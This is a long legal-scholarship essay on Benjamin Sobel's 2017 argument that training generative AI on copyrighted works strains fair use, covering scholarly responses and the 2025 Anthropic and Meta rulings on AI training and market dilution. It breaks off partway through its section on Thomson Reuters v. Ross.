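# Benjamin Sobel's "Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis" and its reception since generative AI

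## What Sobel argued in 2017

Benjamin Sobel is an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin Law School who studies how law and technology turn raw information into something with legal significance. In 2017, most writing on AI and copyright concerned whether a computer can be an author. Sobel instead asked whether a company may copy novels, songs or pictures without permission to build a program that makes new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, Sobel (2017) argued that American law might well not allow it, and that a court ruling either way would do damage. Sobel (2019) restated the argument more briefly for the US Patent and Trademark Office in *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* and attached the full article.

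Programs of this kind, now called generative AI, came into wide public use some years later, and lawsuits against their makers followed. Readers have since returned to the article. Sobel (2025) lists a citation in the 2024 Economic Report of the President on his curriculum vitae. Students using the course notes *AI and Infringement* discuss whether the analysis changes once AI makes creative works, though such works were Sobel's main subject from the start.

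### Fair use and the Google Books case

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy and adapt a work. The right covers her expression, the particular way she puts things, but not the facts or ideas she conveys. Copyright's purpose, according to the Second Circuit in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), is to expand public knowledge by rewarding the people who add to it. For nearly three hundred years, courts have accepted that absolute control over copying would sometimes defeat that purpose. Fair use, the American defence that grew out of this, excuses some unauthorised copying, but the party that copied has to prove that the defence applies.

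Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors set out in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect of the use on the work's market or value. Most of the argument is about the first and fourth factors. Under the first, judges mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. A film adaptation transforms a novel in the everyday sense, but the right to make it still belongs to the novelist. Under the fourth, judges ask whether the copy gives buyers a substitute for the original. The two questions are related because a use with a very different purpose is less likely to take the original's customers.

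Computers routinely copy whole works, and from the 1990s courts had to decide how copyright law applied to that copying. They excused a games company that copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible cartridges, and search engines that stored small versions of photographs. Scholars, notably Matthew Sag and James Grimmelmann, called this kind of copying non-expressive use, meaning copying by computer to extract facts or functions from works without using their protected expression. Sobel described *Authors Guild v. Google* as the capstone of this line of cases.

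Google had scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries without asking the authors. Anyone could search the text, learn which books contained a term and how often, and see up to three snippets of a book for each term, each about an eighth of a page. Judge Pierre Leval, for whom Sobel later clerked, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion. He found the search function highly transformative because it supplied information about books. He also found that the snippets did not replace the books, since researchers working for the authors had searched for weeks without recovering as much as 16% of any text.

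Leval conceded that Google would cost authors some sales. His example was a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds 1921 in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. Sales lost this way do not count under the fourth factor, because the snippet replaces the book only as a source of a fact, and copyright does not protect facts.

Sobel noticed that Leval left unclear how far the fourth factor reaches beyond protected expression, and much of Sobel's own argument depends on that question. In some passages Leval limited the relevant harm to readers' interest in protected expression. Elsewhere he asked only whether the copy could replace the original, and he counted it in Google's favor that it withheld snippets of cookbooks and dictionaries, although many people buy those for their facts.

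### From facts about books to the way authors write

Machine learning builds a program from examples, called training data, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Early story-writing programs worked from hand-made "story grammars" and raised few copyright problems. A machine learning model may need thousands or millions of works, and somebody usually has to copy them first. That copying is infringement on its face, whatever the model later produces, unless the copier has a licence or a defence such as fair use.

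Sobel thought fair use covered some training on copyrighted works, such as training a facial recognition system on news photographs. The engineers copy the photographs, but only to learn the geometry of the faces, which no photographer authored. He was concerned about expressive machine learning, his term for training that draws value from how authors express things, usually to generate new works. He admitted that he could not define the term precisely and expected courts to settle its limits. He argued that the reasoning of the Google Books case does not apply to such training, because the developer does more than collect facts about works.

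Sobel's main example was a Google experiment. In late 2015 Google added Smart Reply to Inbox, one of its email services. The feature offered users up to three ready-made answers to a message, and engineers had trained its first version on 238 million emails. In May 2016 six researchers described training a program on BookCorpus, a collection of ebooks popular in academic research, to produce new, coherent sentences that could make Smart Reply more conversational. According to AWP's news item *Should Google Ask Authors Before Using Their Books for AI Research?* (2016), the collection contained over 11,000 books, most of them fiction. Many seem to have come from the ebook distributor Smashwords and to have carried its standard notice, which licensed the book for the reader's "personal enjoyment only". Google did not notify, credit or pay the authors.

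A Google spokesman defended this as fair use, saying that it did not harm the authors and that its purpose was very different from theirs. He also said that romance novels made good training data because they often repeat the same ideas, which lets a model learn many ways of saying one thing, and because their language is richer than that of most non-fiction. Sobel thought this explanation undid the defence, because copyright protects the varied wording novelists use, though not the ideas they express.

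Daniel Schönberger, Google's head of legal for Switzerland and Austria, writing in a personal capacity, had defended the research on another ground. He argued that the researchers had analysed only the building blocks and patterns of human language, which belong to everybody. They did not need the authors' ideas, he said, and nothing expressive from the novels reappeared in the program's sentences.

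Sobel answered by citing Google's own research paper, in which the researchers credited the model with capturing style, topic and high-level features of syntax, which are much more than building blocks. He added that a pattern does not fall into the public domain just because a machine can detect it. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee had held that copyright protects the "pattern" of a play, meaning its sequence of events and the interplay of its characters. Other engineers were already using BookCorpus to match passages in novels with scenes in their film versions. Sobel also thought it might not matter whether the model's output infringed, since a person who copies a novel to read it infringes whether or not she later writes anything like it.

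The appeal to style is the weaker part of this reply. Copyright does not normally protect a style or a topic, so a model could capture both without containing anything protected. The comparison with a human reader is harder to rebut because it rests on the act of copying rather than on what the program retained.

Sobel concluded that the use might be fair, but not obviously so. Owners who register their copyrights in time may claim statutory damages without proving loss. These range from $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum available only for wilful infringement. For 11,000 registered novels, the total would be between about $8 million and $1.65 billion. Sobel reported only that some of the copyrights were registered, and he thought a lawsuit over this particular research unlikely.

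### Why later productivity does not excuse the copying

An expressive use can still be fair, as parodies and collages show, and a company could argue that its model also makes something new out of what it copies. Sobel approached this argument through *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court's case on home video recorders. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, distinguished productive uses, which give the public some benefit beyond the original, from uses that merely consume the work. The distinction has been influential, but Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, had challenged it by pointing out that a teacher who copies material just to broaden his own understanding is also being productive.

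Sobel used Stevens's example of the teacher to argue the opposite side. The teacher has to pay for what he reads, even if it inspires him to write new scholarship. Sobel argued that training a model is likewise consumption for the sake of later production, so the later production should not excuse it. In an interview with De Geyter (2017), *The Dilemma Of Fair Use And Expressive Machine Learning*, he said more plainly that he cannot download an infringing copy of an album just because listening to it will help him write better music.

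The comparison with human readers doesn't quite fit BookCorpus. Google's spokesman described the novels as free ebooks, and people who read free ebooks don't pay for them either. But those readers accept a licence for personal enjoyment, which hardly covers a company improving a commercial email service.

### Lost licence fees and replaced authors

Sobel argued on the fourth fair use factor that authors lose licence fees and may lose their livelihoods. He based the argument about fees on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The publishers had set up a clearance centre that sold permission to photocopy, so the copying cost them income. The judges counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

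Sobel argued that training data had such a market, even though nobody buys volumes of other people's emails and one romance novel adds next to nothing to a model. He reasoned that if a model has value, each item of training data contributes to it in some tiny way, and that companies were already acquiring such items by contract. Facebook, Google and Amazon offered services to users, who in return accepted terms that licensed what they posted. Google had also been willing to negotiate over "non-display" uses of books, including internal research, in a proposed settlement with authors, which a judge rejected in 2011. If fair use covered all commercial training, companies could bypass this market.

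This is weak evidence of a market for novels. The platforms' terms cover what users upload, so a novelist who never posted her book took no part in the exchange. The argument also depends on the earlier argument about expression. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit rejected the authors' claim to lost licensing income, partly because an author has no exclusive right to supply information about her work. By that reasoning, a lost training licence can count as market harm only if training uses more than information about the work.

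Sobel illustrated his bolder claim, about authors' livelihoods, with Jukedeck, a company whose program composed music to order. Customers chose the length, tempo, mood, genre and instruments, and received a new track for less than it cost to license a conventional recording. They could also buy the copyright outright. Jukedeck had not fully disclosed its training data, and the part it had released was in the public domain. But it offered drum 'n' bass and synthpop, genres no more than about forty years old, so Sobel inferred that at least some of the music used to train the program for them was probably under copyright. He used the example to show how a fair use defence would proceed, not to accuse the company of infringement.

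A Jukedeck track can take work from composers without resembling any particular song. Under the fourth factor, judges also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and Sobel had no doubt that part of the market for compositions would then become fully automated. He saw similar risks for sports and financial reporters. He therefore concluded that expressive machine learning could replace authors themselves as well as the individual works in the training data.

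Sobel called the threat new and cited no decision in which a court had counted that kind of loss. In an ordinary case, the plaintiff loses customers to a copy, but here she loses them to a rival work that may contain nothing of hers. Leval's opinion had left unclear whether the fourth factor covers competition from such a work.

### The fair use dilemma

Although these arguments favor authors, Sobel wrote that a categorical ruling that training infringes copyright would be disastrous. Datasets can contain hundreds of thousands or millions of works, so statutory damages could cripple even a powerful company, though each work contributed almost nothing. One adverse judgment might deter other developers or lead them to move to a country with looser rules. It might also entrench the firms that could afford good data and leave everyone else with freely available material and whatever biases it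 contains.

Ruling that training is fair use, by contrast, would let companies profit from authors' expression without paying them, in order to build technology that may deprive those authors of their living. Sobel linked this to the Obama White House's forecast that AI would shift income from labour to capital, and he doubted that a safety net for displaced workers would arrive soon. He also cited, as an extreme concern, Grimmelmann's suggestion that unrestricted reading by machines could hasten a dangerous superintelligence. The fair use dilemma is that ruling training unlawful would cripple a valuable technology, while ruling it fair would take earnings from authors.

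Sobel's argument rests partly on a claim about who benefits from fair use. In the copyright disputes of the 1990s and early 2000s, large companies owned the works and ordinary people wanted to use them, so broad fair use helped the weaker party. Sobel thought the internet had reversed these positions. Ordinary people now own the copyright in vast quantities of posts, pictures and videos, and a few platforms make money from them. He told De Geyter that Big Users tend to have more power than Little Content. He argued that fair use for commercial training would therefore move wealth from the public to large firms, which could use their improved services to attract still more data. He expected fair use to keep protecting academic research and some artistic projects.

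But the biggest platforms need this subsidy least. Sobel acknowledged that their terms of service already let them train on what users upload. Google didn't need novelists' permission to train Smart Reply if it was content for the feature to write like Gmail users. If courts rejected fair use, competitors without such data would therefore suffer most, which is one of the harms Sobel predicted from a ruling for authors.

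### Payment without a veto

Sobel looked for a way to pay authors without letting them stop the technology. His precedent was the Audio Home Recording Act, with which Congress settled a dispute over digital audio tape recorders. The music industry had threatened to sue the makers of these devices, which produced perfect copies. The Act imposed a levy on digital recorders and recording media, directed the proceeds to two funds for musicians and rights holders, and barred the lawsuits. Sobel suggested that AI companies could likewise pay a statutory charge in exchange for immunity. Because individual contributions are so hard to price, the money might go to artistic charities, programmes for people trying to live by creative work, or a general safety net instead of to individual authors. He thought legislators could present the scheme as a bargain, since an honest reading of fair use put the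 future of expressive AI at risk.

Sobel acknowledged that the precedent had not worked well. The Act's definitions were so narrow that they did not cover the maker of an MP3 player. He left others to decide how large an AI levy should be and how to distribute it. He also suggested that a judge could treat a model as a derivative work, an adaptation of its training data, and award authors a share of the profits without letting them destroy the model. Judge Learned Hand had once called dividing profits in this way an insoluble problem. Sobel doubted that judges would resolve a crisis that legal doctrine had produced.

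### Market-encroaching use

By December 2019, Sobel was a student at Harvard Law School, and the Patent and Trademark Office had asked the public whether existing law dealt adequately with copying works to develop AI. Sobel answered that it did for non-expressive uses but not for "market-encroaching" uses, his new term for those that take in copyrighted expression for a purpose that endangers the market for that expression. His earlier term, "expressive machine learning," described what developers take from works and why, which is mainly a matter for the first fair use factor. The new term includes danger to the market in its definition and so combines the first factor with the fourth.

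He illustrated the difference with two programs. One exposes a book as plagiarised and ruins its sales, but only by spreading information about the book. The other generates music, undercuts the composers whose work it was trained on, and might force them out of stock and background music. Only the second kind of loss should weigh against fair use. Defining that loss does not establish that it occurs, so someone would still have to show that a given model endangers a given market.

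He also complained that fair use either condemns such uses entirely or permits them outright, and he considered foreign alternatives. A 2019 European Union directive let rights holders opt out of text and data mining. He found this too broad, because it might let authors block even the extraction of facts, and too narrow, because authors could only refuse or allow the use for free. Japan had made an exception for uses not intended for enjoying the thoughts or emotion in a work, which was closer to his own distinction. Neither law provided for payment, and he urged American policymakers to encourage uses that included it.

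Sobel said little about the works that AI systems produce. He recognized that an output might infringe and that the law would struggle with some cases, such as a program trained on every funk recording except James Brown's that could still produce something very like James Brown. But he set infringing outputs aside because other scholars had already written more about them and because AI works in 2017 were, in his view, novelties rather than compelling substitutes for human expression. His account of AI replacing authors was therefore a prediction, despite the example of Jukedeck.

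His argument yields six claims that later events can test, though not all in the same way:

1. Training a generative model on authors' expression is not non-expressive use, so the reasoning of *Authors Guild v. Google* does not excuse it. This is a reading of the law, and it assumes that models do extract protected expression.
2. Lost fees for training licences count as market harm under the fourth factor. This is also a reading of the law, together with a factual claim that a market for training data already exists.
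3. The replacement of authors, and not only of single works, counts as market harm. Whether it counts is a reading of the law; that it will happen is a forecast.
4. Both simple outcomes, a ruling of infringement and a ruling of fair use, would be bad. This combines forecasts about the consequences with a value judgment about them.
5. Fair use for commercial training would favour large firms over creators. This is a forecast about who gains, and Sobel's objection to it is a value judgment.
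6. Compensation by levy is a better course than either simple outcome. This is a value judgment, though it relies on a forecast that a levy could work.

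## Who has adopted, disputed or revised the argument

Scholars who discuss Sobel's article mostly debate his first claim, that training a generative model on authors' expression does not qualify as non-expressive use. They disagree about why Google's copying of books was harmless. One explanation is that Google drew value only from facts about the books, not from the authors' expression. Another is that hardly any of that expression reached a new audience. Google's search engine fits both explanations, so the Second Circuit did not have to choose between them. But a model that learns from novels how to write and then writes something new may fit only the second.

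### Learning from photographs and learning from songs

In *Fair Learning* (2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey judged copying by what the copier wants from a work. They argued that developers should generally be free to train on copyrighted works because most want only the parts that copyright doesn't protect. The developers of a self-driving car need photographs of stop signs but have no interest in the photographer's lighting or composition. Lemley and Casey would presume such copying fair under the first fair use factor, even when the developer copies whole works, including fiction.

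They also argued that a right to refuse would usually stop the use altogether instead of getting authors paid, because a training set can include works by millions of owners, many of whom nobody can identify. They compared this to Electronic Arts, which gave up its college football video game after a court held that thousands of former players could each block it. Sobel had feared much the same result from a ruling against training. They also cited him with approval for the view that fair use should cover copying done solely to remove bias from an expressive program.

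They disagreed with Sobel about licence fees. They cited his article for the possibility that AI companies would be natural customers for licences, but thought the argument from lost fees was circular. A developer deprives an author of a fee only if it needed a licence, and that is what the court is trying to decide. They also thought that the oil company in *Texaco*, Sobel's main authority on lost fees, had a plausible claim to fair use, because its scientists wanted the data in the articles and not the prose. The *Texaco* judges counted only fees lost in existing or likely markets, but this limit does little to remove the circularity when a technology is new, because whether a market develops depends partly on whether courts require licences.

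Lemley and Casey found music generators a harder case, using the example of MuseNet, an OpenAI program that could turn a few seconds of a song into a full piece in another artist's style. The developers of such a program want the songs' expression itself, and its output may compete with the songs in the training data. Lemley and Casey thought this made the case for fair use closer but did not defeat it. They noted that people learn music by singing other people's songs, and suggested that perhaps an AI should be free to learn what makes an Ariana Grande song an Ariana Grande song. They considered a system designed to write new pop songs in Taylor Swift's style more like a substitute, and doubted that fair use would protect it if its songs were similar enough to infringe.

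These two defenders of training shared much of Sobel's test but disagreed with him about how much follows from it. They quoted his complaint that companies "extract value from authors' protected expression" as one of several criticisms that might sway a court. They answered that the law celebrates an artist who learns from someone else's song and writes a better one, and they saw no obvious reason to treat a machine differently.

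### The case against the AI companies

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, used the same distinction in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) to argue that AI companies are infringing copyright. She wrote that Sobel had "presciently observed" in 2017 that machine learning can take value from the way authors express ideas, and she agreed with him that this separates machine learning from the copying in the Google Books case. She cited the Ariana Grande example from Lemley and Casey as making a similar point, and noted that Lemley was now defending Stability AI, which makes an image generator, against a lawsuit by artists.

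Her praise is for one observation, not the whole article, and similar praise is hard to find elsewhere. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, urged everyone in the field to read a later essay by Sobel, *Copyright Accelerationism*.

Charlesworth went further than Sobel, who had allowed that training a generative model might be fair. She concluded that all four factors weigh against finding such training fair and that no precedent excuses it. She argued in part that the works remain in the model, whereas AI companies maintain that it keeps only information about them. She quotes Anthropic's October 2023 submission to the Copyright Office, which called the copying "merely an intermediate step" towards extracting unprotected elements. Developers break a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into numbers that record its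 position in relation to the others. In her view, this encodes the text in the model, which relies on it to produce output. If so, the company exploits the works for as long as it runs the model.

Sobel's argument does not need this claim, because his comparison with a human reader rests on the act of copying, whatever the copier retains.

### Whether anyone receives the expression

Matthew Sag's *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024) described the technology differently. A language model learns by predicting the next token. Before training, it is as likely to continue "the girl with the dark" with "propeller" as with "hair". Training makes "hair" more probable through the combined effect of many texts rather than any single one. Sag concluded that models usually learn at a level too abstract for copyright to protect.

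Sag admitted exceptions. A model is more likely to memorise a work that appears many times in its training data, and image generators can produce a recognisable Snoopy because the data contain so many similar pictures of him. Sag therefore doubted that a model prone to extensive memorisation would qualify as non-expressive use. These exceptions partly support Charlesworth's description, but it covers training works in general, and a model that can reproduce Snoopy may retain nothing recognisable of most other works.

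Sag's legal argument, which does not depend on what the developer wants, is that copyright protects an author's interest in controlling how her original expression reaches the public. The makers of *Rear Window* needed a licence for the short story behind it, however much they added, because the film carried the story's expression to new audiences. When a model's output resembles no particular work, no author's expression has reached a new audience, even if the output is a poem. In the essay, Sag thanks Sobel and Lemley for their feedback but does not cite Sobel's article. He does repeat a passage that he first wrote to rebut Sobel by name, in which he says that new expression "shows that the system is working".

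Sag's theory also suggests an answer to Sobel's comparison with a human reader. Sag did not regard the copying in *Texaco* as non-expressive use, because the scientists wanted the articles in order to consult them, as any buyer would. When a developer copies a novel for training, nobody has to read the copy. Sag thinks this matters because the author's protected interest is not at stake until her expression reaches people, whereas Sobel considers drawing value from expression a use of it even if only a machine processes it.

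The Copyright Act does not settle this. It gives authors control over copying, and Sag accepts that assembling training data usually involves such copying, but whether the copying is excused depends on the four fair use factors. He derived his principle from patterns elsewhere in the law, such as the rule that judges compare two works as an ordinary observer would. He also relied on earlier decisions, of which *Sega* may be the most helpful to him. The company that copied Sega's software then sold games for Sega's console, and the court excused the copying because the new games contained none of Sega's protected expression. Charlesworth distinguishes such cases because the copier had a functional aim, which in *Sega* was compatibility with the console. *Sega* therefore shows that a copier may sometimes compete with the owner, but it does not decide whether copying is excused when the copier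 wanted the creative content.

### What a developer should pay for

Defenders of training have been more receptive to Sobel's example of the teacher, who has to pay for what he reads. Lemley and Casey expected developers to pay for many works that are not freely available online, because their theory excuses the copying but may not give a right of access. Sag thought commercial developers who bypass the market for access without a compelling reason weaken the incentives that copyright is meant to create. He noted a widespread assumption that OpenAI, Meta and Google had trained models on shadow libraries, sites that distribute pirated books and papers. But he would not make lawful access an absolute requirement, because a publisher might refuse to sell any copy unless the buyer promised not to analyse it by computer.

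This concession is limited, because a teacher who buys a book pays only the price of one copy. The example supports charging a developer that much, but it does not by itself justify a separate fee for training, which Sobel wanted courts to count as a loss under the fourth factor.

Changes in the licensing market have strengthened Sobel's position on that fee. In 2021 Lemley and Casey wrote that no organisation existed to license individual works for training, and that one able to gather all the necessary rights was a long way off. By 2025 Charlesworth was describing a rapidly developing market for training licences. But that market covers only some works, so the objection that developers cannot find the owners of the rest still stands.

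Sag disputed Sobel's claim that replacing authors counts as market harm. He conceded that a court might find it unfair to systematically extract unprotected material from a body of related works and use it in a way that removes the incentive to produce more of them. But copyright encourages people to compete by using one another's ideas and techniques, and he feared that such a rule would blur the line between copyright and unfair competition law. He concluded that harm to authors and artists as a class should not count unless the use substitutes more directly for their expression.

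Sag objected more generally to judges using fair use to make economic policy. On that view, the case against the image-generator companies Stability AI and Midjourney should not depend on whether their software creates more jobs than it destroys. Sag acknowledged, however, that the Supreme Court had taken a broader view in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), where it weighed the public benefits of the defendant's copying. If Sag is right, much of Sobel's argument about large firms and individual creators is a matter for legislators rather than judges. Sobel might not object, since his proposed levy would need legislation anyway.

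Edward Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025) recounts how university researchers discovered, after decades of work, that larger and more varied datasets improve models. This history could help a company under the first fair use factor by connecting its copying with research. It is a weaker reply to Sobel, who objected to commercial training.

After the first court rulings on generative AI, Sag, in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, still held that training has a strong claim to fair use, but he expected the claim to fail in some contexts, partly because models memorise some works and not others. He argued that companies that monitor and filter their models' outputs will protect their fair use defence and lay the foundation for a licensing industry. His template was Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Such a system would presumably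 pay owners whose works appear in outputs. Sobel's levy, by contrast, was meant for works that help to train a model but never reappear.

### Citations in Washington

The Copyright Office took a position between Charlesworth's and Sag's in a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025. It did not accept that training a generative model is inherently non-expressive, since a language model absorbs how authors select and arrange their words. It also rejected the argument that training is like human learning, because fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. But it expected some training to be fair and some not. It looked most favourably on non-commercial research that does not lead to copies in a model's output, and least favourably on companies that use vast numbers of works, especially pirated ones, to produce competing content. It accepted that market dilution,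 a flood of AI works that do not themselves infringe, could count as market harm. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop. The Office's reasoning about expression and learning is close to Sobel's, but the similarity is not evidence that it drew on his article.

The President's Council of Economic Advisers cited Sobel briefly in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 Economic Report of the President. It cited him, in a parenthesis with one other work, for the general point that decisions by regulators and courts will help determine whether and how people adopt AI. In the same paragraph, it discussed the lawsuits over fair use and cited other writers on them, including Sag. It cited the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson on the difficulty of bargaining with many different authors, which Sobel had also stressed. The Council took no side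 on whether training is fair use, and wrote that how existing law can be adapted to AI was in many cases still an open question.

Lawyers cited the article before generative AI came into wide use. Sobel lists two friend-of-the-court briefs that cite it, both filed in *Google v. Oracle* in February 2020. One was from the News Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, and the other was from the Digital Justice Foundation. The case was a major fair use dispute, but it concerned software interfaces that Google had copied from the Java programming platform for its Android phones, not AI training. The Supreme Court ruled for Google.

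### From training data to style

Sobel has kept the main distinction of the 2017 article. His chapter *A Taxonomy of Training Data* (2021) separates public-domain and licensed works from copyrighted works that developers use without permission. It then divides the unlicensed uses by whether they encroach on the market for the works, the test he had proposed to the Patent and Trademark Office in 2019. He has also kept the comparison with human readers. His February 2024 essay in *The Economist* was headlined "Don't give AI free access to work denied to humans".

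The larger change is that Sobel now writes about what the models produce, a subject he mostly set aside in 2017. By August 2019 he had drafted *Elements of Style*, on how courts decide whether two works are too similar. Lemley and Casey cited the unpublished draft for his view that fair use would probably not excuse an AI that makes new art in an existing artist's style. They also cited it on the "fickle" way courts judge similarity in different kinds of work. Sobel dates the published version to 2025 and added generative AI to its subtitle.

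In *Elements of Style*, Sobel rejects the description of image generators as collage machines, which artists had used in their lawsuit against Stability AI. That description would have helped the artists' case, because a program that pasted together pieces of existing pictures would put copied expression into everything it made. Sobel's view of how the technology works therefore seems closer to Sag's than to Charlesworth's. He does not have to retract anything from 2017, because his claim about training never required that a model contain pieces of the works.

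Sobel's later interest in similarity also bears on a weakness in the 2017 article, its appeal to style. If courts judge similarity as inconsistently as he argues, an artist might sometimes win a case over an image that copies little more than her style. But her claim would rest on the model's output, and an author whose style never appears in an output would still need the 2017 argument about training.

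## How courts have ruled on AI training and market harm

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether companies could train language models on books without permission. Both found the training to be fair use, though one thought that most companies in the same position should lose. An appeals court has since ruled against a company that trained a legal search engine. As of early November 2026, no court had decided the fair use question in the main cases against OpenAI. Sobel's curriculum vitae of August 2025 lists no court opinion that cites his 2017 article, so the comparisons between his claims and these rulings do not come from the judges.

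### Training as transformative use

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Three authors sued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal., 23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He ruled that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). He also found the scanning fair, because each digital copy replaced a printed book that Anthropic had paid for. But he held that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library.

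According to the law blog IP Update, Alsup compared training with the way people read, learn and then write something new. Sobel had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic must pay for its books, as the teacher in Sobel's example does, but owes nothing more for training on them.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Alsup weighed the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, against Anthropic because it had chosen the books for their expressive qualities. The authors argued that the company wanted the books' creative elements and not only the parts copyright doesn't protect. Alsup replied that a person could read the modern classics for their exceptional expression, memorise them and imitate a blend of their best writing without infringing copyright. He therefore accepted much of Sobel's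 premise, that training takes value from expression, but thought it harmless when none of the authors' expression reached the public. That is close to Sag's reason for excusing training, although Alsup did not describe the copying as non-expressive.

Judge Alsup did distinguish the Google Books case when he ruled on the pirated library, but not on Sobel's ground. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes his reasons: Anthropic had no authorised copies to start from, and it did not use every copy for training. He also distinguished *Sega*, partly because the company in that case had bought the cartridges it copied.

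Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries to train its Llama models. PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training* puts the number of books at 666. Chhabria also found the use highly transformative. People read the books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta had built a general tool that can draft emails, summarise documents and write computer code. Anthropic had lost part of its case over piracy, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloading by the purpose it served, so it did not defeat Meta's defence of its training.

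Chhabria rejected the non-expressive rationale more directly than Alsup had. Meta said that it had used the books only for their functional elements, but Chhabria answered that people express ideas through word choice, word order and syntax. Meta's own evidence made its argument harder to defend, because one of its expert witnesses called books "long but consistent" and the company valued them for keeping to one style and a coherent structure for hundreds of pages. Google's spokesman had praised the language of romance novels in much the same way in 2016.

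Both rulings are therefore consistent with Sobel's narrower point, since neither judge excused generative training as mere fact-gathering. He had expected more to follow from that point, but both judges treated the new product as a strong reason to excuse the copying, and he had argued that it should not be one.

### Lost licence fees

Both judges refused to count as market harm the fees that authors lose when a company trains on their books without a licence. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Chhabria called the argument for counting these fees a clear loser. Like Lemley and Casey, he thought it circular, because counting them against a transformative use would make the fourth factor favour the owner in every case.

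In *Texaco*, Sobel's main authority on fees, the Second Circuit had not found the photocopying transformative. The cases are consistent if an owner can claim lost licensing fees only when the use is not transformative. But Sobel's second claim then depends on showing, under the first factor, that training is not transformative, and evidence that companies buy training data is not enough to establish the claim without that showing.

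The facts in *Kadrey* gave some support to his belief that such a market existed. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company approached several major publishers. Some did not reply, and only one proposed a price. Meta also found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and no organisation could license the books collectively.

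In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from the shadow library LibGen. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen held most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed. Sobel had feared that companies would bypass the market in this way, but Meta's earlier difficulties with licensing also support Lemley and Casey's warning that copyright owners would be hard to find.

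### Market dilution and the replacement of authors

Although Chhabria ruled for Meta, he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a flood of AI works could dilute the market for the originals. A model trained on biographies, for instance, might produce endless new ones. He thought Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some of theirs. He also expected typical romance and spy novels to lose readers, but was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

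This is the closest either judge came to Sobel's third claim, that replacing authors counts as market harm. Sobel and Chhabria both described a loss that occurs even if no output resembles any particular work, and both worried that people would stop creating. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*, Chhabria feared that AI-generated books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed or selling enough to go on writing.

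But Chhabria's theory is narrower than Sobel's. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copied work, so he asked what would happen to sales of the books Meta had used. Sobel was concerned with authors' livelihoods, including commissions for music or reporting not yet produced. A composer who loses her next job to a program has suffered the harm Sobel described, but under Chhabria's theory she would need to show falling demand for the songs in the training data. The prospects of the next Agatha Christie help explain why the law should care about dilution, but she may have no book in the training data, and without one she would have no claim of her own.

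Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also produce an explosion of competing works, and held that such competition was not the "competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act". Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

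Alsup's position is the more conventional, because copyright ordinarily does not shield authors from competitors who copy nothing protected. The wording of the statute gives Chhabria some support, since it refers to the effect of the use on the market and does not require that the harm come from an infringing work. His point about scale also answers the schoolroom comparison well, but it does not settle how many competing works there must be before ordinary competition becomes a reason to refuse fair use. The two judges sit in the same district, and neither can bind the other. The Copyright Office had endorsed dilution in principle a month before the rulings.

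Despite his discussion of dilution, Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment, a decision without trial. The authors had not mentioned the theory in their complaint, and they offered no evidence that Llama's outputs would reduce sales of their own books. He stressed that the ruling applied only to these thirteen authors. Meta had the burden of proving fair use. But because the use was highly transformative, the authors needed to win decisively on the fourth factor, as Mondaq's *Second district court finds fair use in evaluating use of copyrighted works* explains.

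Future plaintiffs may struggle to gather evidence because they would have to link a fall in sales to AI-written books, and then to the copying of protected works. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain books would flood the market just as badly, the unlicensed copying did not cause the harm. Sobel did not address this problem of proof in 2017. His inference that automated music would displace composers may be correct without providing the evidence Chhabria asked for.

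### A search engine that competed with Westlaw

The third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, concerned a program that did not generate text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions, which are not under copyright.

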